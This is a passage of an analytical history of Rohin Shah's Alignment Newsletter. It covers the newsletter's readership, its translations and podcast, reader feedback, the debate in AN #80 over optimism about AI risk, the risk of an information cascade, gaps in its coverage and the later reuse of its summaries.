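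- four from the "x-risk community", people concerned with threats to humanity's survival or long-term future
- two AI researchers sympathetic to that concern
- six researchers with no publicly obvious interest in it
- three students
- three other people interested in AI and existential risk
- two people involved with AI startups
- five he could not easily find

Four out of 25 corresponds to about 140 people on the whole list, which fits Shah's estimate. But the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 310, so it is only weak support for his figure. It is better evidence that a large part of the audience worked outside the field, because even if all five people he couldn't find belonged to the x-risk community, only nine of the 25 would. Shah found it very hard to work out why anyone he didn't already know had subscribed.

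A commenter tried to explain the total using surveys of effective altruists. If the community has about 10,000 people, 16% of them consider AI risk a top priority, and half of those are thinking about a career in it, that gives roughly 1,000 people. Shah called this "roughly plausible", though he would have guessed that only 100 to 200 people were trying to enter the field. The calculation is too imprecise to settle the matter, because the commenter thought that the survey reached between 10% and 70% of the community, and that range alone allows any answer from about 300 to 2,000.

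Shah was surprised that outsiders found the newsletter worth reading, since he wrote for specialists and left much of their jargon unexplained. The only explanation he found plausible was that it was easier to understand than he thought. He also suggested that people might use it as a list of links, get an illusion of understanding from the summaries, or enjoy feeling part of an elite who could follow the jargon. A second-year college student replied that the last explanation "might be me at this point!"

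### Forums, Mandarin and audio

The newsletter also had readers beyond its 889 email subscribers, because Shah reposted issues on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and shared them on Twitter. One LessWrong reader, who browsed the newsletter without subscribing, wondered whether casual readers used the forum while serious readers used email. Shah doubted that the split was that clear, because he thought many email subscribers skimmed too.

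By the newsletter's first anniversary, Xiaohu Zhu had begun translating it into Mandarin. Shah copied the translations to his website and hoped they would reach AI researchers in China. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many read them.

Robert Miles, who also makes videos about AI safety, recorded issues of the newsletter for Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*. The podcast had started by 20 November 2019, when AN #74, Shah's *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts* (2019), linked to an audio version that "may not be up yet". AN #74 may well have been the first episode. MyPodcastData's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* lists 100 episodes up to AN #173, which matches the number of issues from AN #74 onwards, although a feed that kept only its latest hundred episodes would look the same. The podcast still had some listeners in February 2026,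 more than three years after its last episode, when it reached number 45 in Apple's British chart for technology news.

### What readers said they got from it

Shah thought the newsletter's most important benefit was telling technical researchers about work outside their own subfield, though this was also the benefit he was least sure of. The strongest support came from a commenter who said its main value was keeping them up to date with all the research in the field, and that they did not know how they would find new papers and posts without it. Another found it extremely helpful for following alignment research and also liked the section on other progress in AI. A third, on the EA Forum, valued the "situational awareness" it gave them. None of the three mentioned a paper from another subfield that had changed their own work, which is what Shah most needed to know.

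He also hoped that newcomers could use the newsletter to learn about AI safety without a mentor. The college student was already doing this, looking up whatever they did not understand in a summary, and said that they had begun to build "a useful knowledge base". But they expected to start research only the following year, and perhaps not in AI safety. Another reader planned to go back through the archive if they took up the subject seriously in a few years. Both accounts show how a beginner might use the newsletter, but neither reader had yet entered the field.

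Among the newsletter's benefits, Shah listed his belief that careful writing about current AI made safety research look better to other AI researchers and gave people a reason to listen to him and to CHAI. No commenter on the LessWrong retrospective said that the newsletter had improved their view of the field, but AI researchers who had been sceptical were unlikely to be reading the comments there. There is more evidence about Shah's own reputation, since the introduction to his talk on recent alignment research calls the newsletter popular and says he is best known for it. It is unclear whether CHAI benefited.

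The last benefit was to subscribers who worked on neither AI safety nor AI policy. Shah knew so little about it that he counted it as zero in his analysis, yet many of the comments came from such people. One described themselves as a layman who helped with infrastructure for technical people and read the newsletter now and then to follow overall trends. Another rarely understood the papers in depth, but found it useful to compare the views in the papers with the summarizers' opinions. These comments suggest that zero was too low, but they don't show that outsiders benefited most, because people who answer a question on a forum are not a fair sample of email subscribers.

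Shah judged that the effects on reputation alone would not have justified his time. He thought the newsletter was worthwhile because people in the field thanked him for it often enough that it had to be helping them somehow. He admitted a "non-negligible chance" that he would change his mind if he understood how. In the retrospective, he asked readers to fill in a short survey on the question, but two years later he was just as uncertain about the newsletter's impact.

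### Why silence was hard to interpret

Shah estimated that, apart from one colleague at CHAI, someone commented on the newsletter's content about once every three or four weeks. His index shows that this was fairly accurate. Of the first 52 issues, 34 have no comments on LessWrong, and the other 18 have 67 in total, including his own replies.

Shah could think of several reasons for the silence. Readers might have treated the newsletter as a list of links and had little to say about it. Or they might have agreed with him because what he wrote was right, but then he might only have been telling them what they already believed. He thought it most likely that he told readers things they hadn't known but accepted immediately. This also worried him, because he agreed with Raemon, a LessWrong user, that people don't learn much from what they accept so easily.

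A commenter gave a more ordinary explanation, that most email subscribers would never see a comment on the forum and that forum readers might have no interest in the particular paper under discussion. The commenter suggested separate forum posts for the most important papers, so that people interested in each one could find each other. Others recommended a regular feedback week or a line in each issue asking for comments. AN #74 has such a line near the top, inviting readers to reply to the email.

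Discussion picked up after the retrospective. Of the 27 issues from AN #53 to #79, 17 have comments, and the 27 average about four comments each, compared with just over one in the first year. Shah also put a topic in each title from AN #54 onwards, which may have helped as much as the request for feedback.

### AN #80

AN #80, published around New Year 2020, has 95 comments on LessWrong, while no earlier issue has more than 15. In it Shah summarized four conversations that the research group AI Impacts held with people who were fairly optimistic about AI risk: Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson, Adam Gleave and Shah himself. According to the title, AI risk might be solved "without additional intervention from longtermists", meaning people who give great weight to humanity's long-term future.

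The four had different reasons for optimism, but Shah found three points in common. They were not convinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and did not expect sudden jumps in what AI could do. They thought the problem would be easier to solve later, when people knew more about powerful AI systems. And they expected ordinary machine learning researchers to work on it once the evidence was clearer. Christiano still estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could halve the loss.

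Readers disputed Christiano's starting assumption that few dangers could each remove a tenth of the future's value. If 100 dangers did so, less than one part in 30,000 would remain, but a commenter called TurnTrout asked why anyone should assume that the future was not that bleak. One reply was that people should plan mainly for worlds in which their efforts can still achieve something, since nearly all the expected value is there. Another commenter pointed out that somebody falling from a 90-storey building could use the same reasoning to plan for a safety net at the bottom. Planning for the net might be sensible, but it would not make the net any more likely to exist. This objection is correct, so the argument can guide decisions but gives no reason for optimism.

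Other readers doubted that machine learning researchers would fix the problem. One argued that they tend to patch a system until it seems to work, and cited the official report on an Uber self-driving car that had killed a pedestrian. Shah guessed that the engineers or managers had known about the danger and accepted it, but agreed that the case was evidence against his position. He also argued at length with a reader about whether an enormous automated search for new AI designs might suddenly find one with general intelligence. Shah answered that a search with a tenth of the budget would already have found something almost as good, so people would have had some warning.

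The researcher Wei Dai objected to the phrase "AI risk". He used it for any existential catastrophe caused by AI, including deliberate misuse and philosophical mistakes, but the interviews seemed to be about systems that work against the people who built them. The summary in AN #80 did blur this distinction. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah had put the chance at about 90% that AI would not cause human extinction "by adversarially optimizing against humans", an extremely rough guess that did not take other researchers' opinions into account. In AN #80 it became a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe of any kind. Shah had left out important qualifications while summarizing his own interview, and readers could notice only because the original was public and someone objected.

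The number of comments is a better measure of disagreement than of quality. LessWrong's voters gave AN #80 a lower score than AN #13, #58 or #69, but its comments show that many readers were willing to argue when Shah took a clear position on a question they had already thought about.

### The risk of an information cascade

Shah considered an information cascade the only possible harm from the newsletter worth discussing, but he thought the risk was small because each issue contained so much that readers would forget most individual ideas. Only a large idea that he repeated often could spread just because everyone had read it in the same place. His best example was his opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that picture was still common among researchers after a year of the newsletter. He also doubted that researchers would adopt a whole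 way of thinking just because their colleagues had.

One commenter agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because the newsletter labelled its opinions and readers could see that they differed from the views of a paper's authors. Shah replied that readers know journalists have opinions too, and still believe them uncritically. Experts in a subject might be hard to mislead, but he was thinking of researchers reading outside their own area. The commenter also expected a field that worried so much about cascades to be less prone to them. Shah thought this was the best reason for confidence, but was not sure it was enough.

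Shah's argument is less reassuring than he intended. If readers forget most of what they read, they also forget much of what he hoped to teach them about other subfields. The Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture survived, so he had not converted the field on a question where people already held strong views. But that is weak evidence about his influence on how researchers saw an obscure paper, when his two paragraphs might be all that most of them ever read about it.

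### What the newsletter left out

Agent foundations was the clearest gap in the newsletter's coverage, and a reader could easily take Shah's silence about it for a judgement. When someone asked for a regular overview of the most important papers, he recommended combining the spreadsheet with somebody else's annual review of the field, but warned that the review might include an agent foundations paper he had never summarized.

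Because the years before 2018 were missing, a newcomer could use the spreadsheet to find the latest response to an idea and still not find the paper that had introduced it. A commenter on the EA Forum suggested using a new paper as a prompt to summarize everything important on its topic. Shah said he had recently begun to do this occasionally.

In 2021 he advised readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. His selection reflected his own view of the field, and even by his own standards he often misjudged an article's importance. He also considered whether other researchers needed to know about an idea, not how much good it would do. A small improvement in how AI systems learn from human feedback, for example, might be very valuable and still not be worth ten minutes of every researcher's time. The advice was useful, but it came after subscribers had been reading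 the newsletter for three years.

### Later uses of the summaries

Shah drew heavily on the newsletter for his survey of the field, *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, which appeared in January 2020. The survey considers about 500 articles and links to more than 300. The newsletter had already summarized most of the linked articles, so he gave many of them only a sentence and told readers to look up the title in the spreadsheet for more. The survey has some of the same gaps as the newsletter. He barely covered interpretability or adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool an AI system) because he had not followed those areas closely enough to write a good summary.

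LessWrong included another of Shah's summaries in a printed collection of writing from 2019, with Shah listed as the author. It covers "Reframing Superintelligence", a long report in which Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI may arrive as many specialized services instead of a single agent. Shah published the summary as a separate post, and it isn't among the issues in his index, so its inclusion shows that people valued his summaries but is weaker evidence about the newsletter.

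The app AI Safety Papers reused the newsletter more directly. It let people explore a database of safety research, which Shah believed contained every article from the newsletter up to a certain date, along with the summaries. The app labelled the summaries "Shah blurb", and he asked the developer to change the label because other people had written some of them. He also asked for links to the original issues, because without them readers could not easily find the opinions, and a summary that referred to "the previous summary" made no sense on its own.

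Other people later started their own digests. Dan Hendrycks, one of the newsletter's first summarizers, launched the ML Safety Newsletter in October 2021 to cover experimental safety research for a wider machine learning audience. Shah recommended it to his subscribers because he had no time to read all the papers in this area and often found them hard to put in context. In spring 2026, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommended a list of newsletters that were mostly commentary, including Epoch AI's weekly one on AI news and Redwood Research's blog about catastrophic risks. It described none of them as a regular digest of other people's alignment papers.
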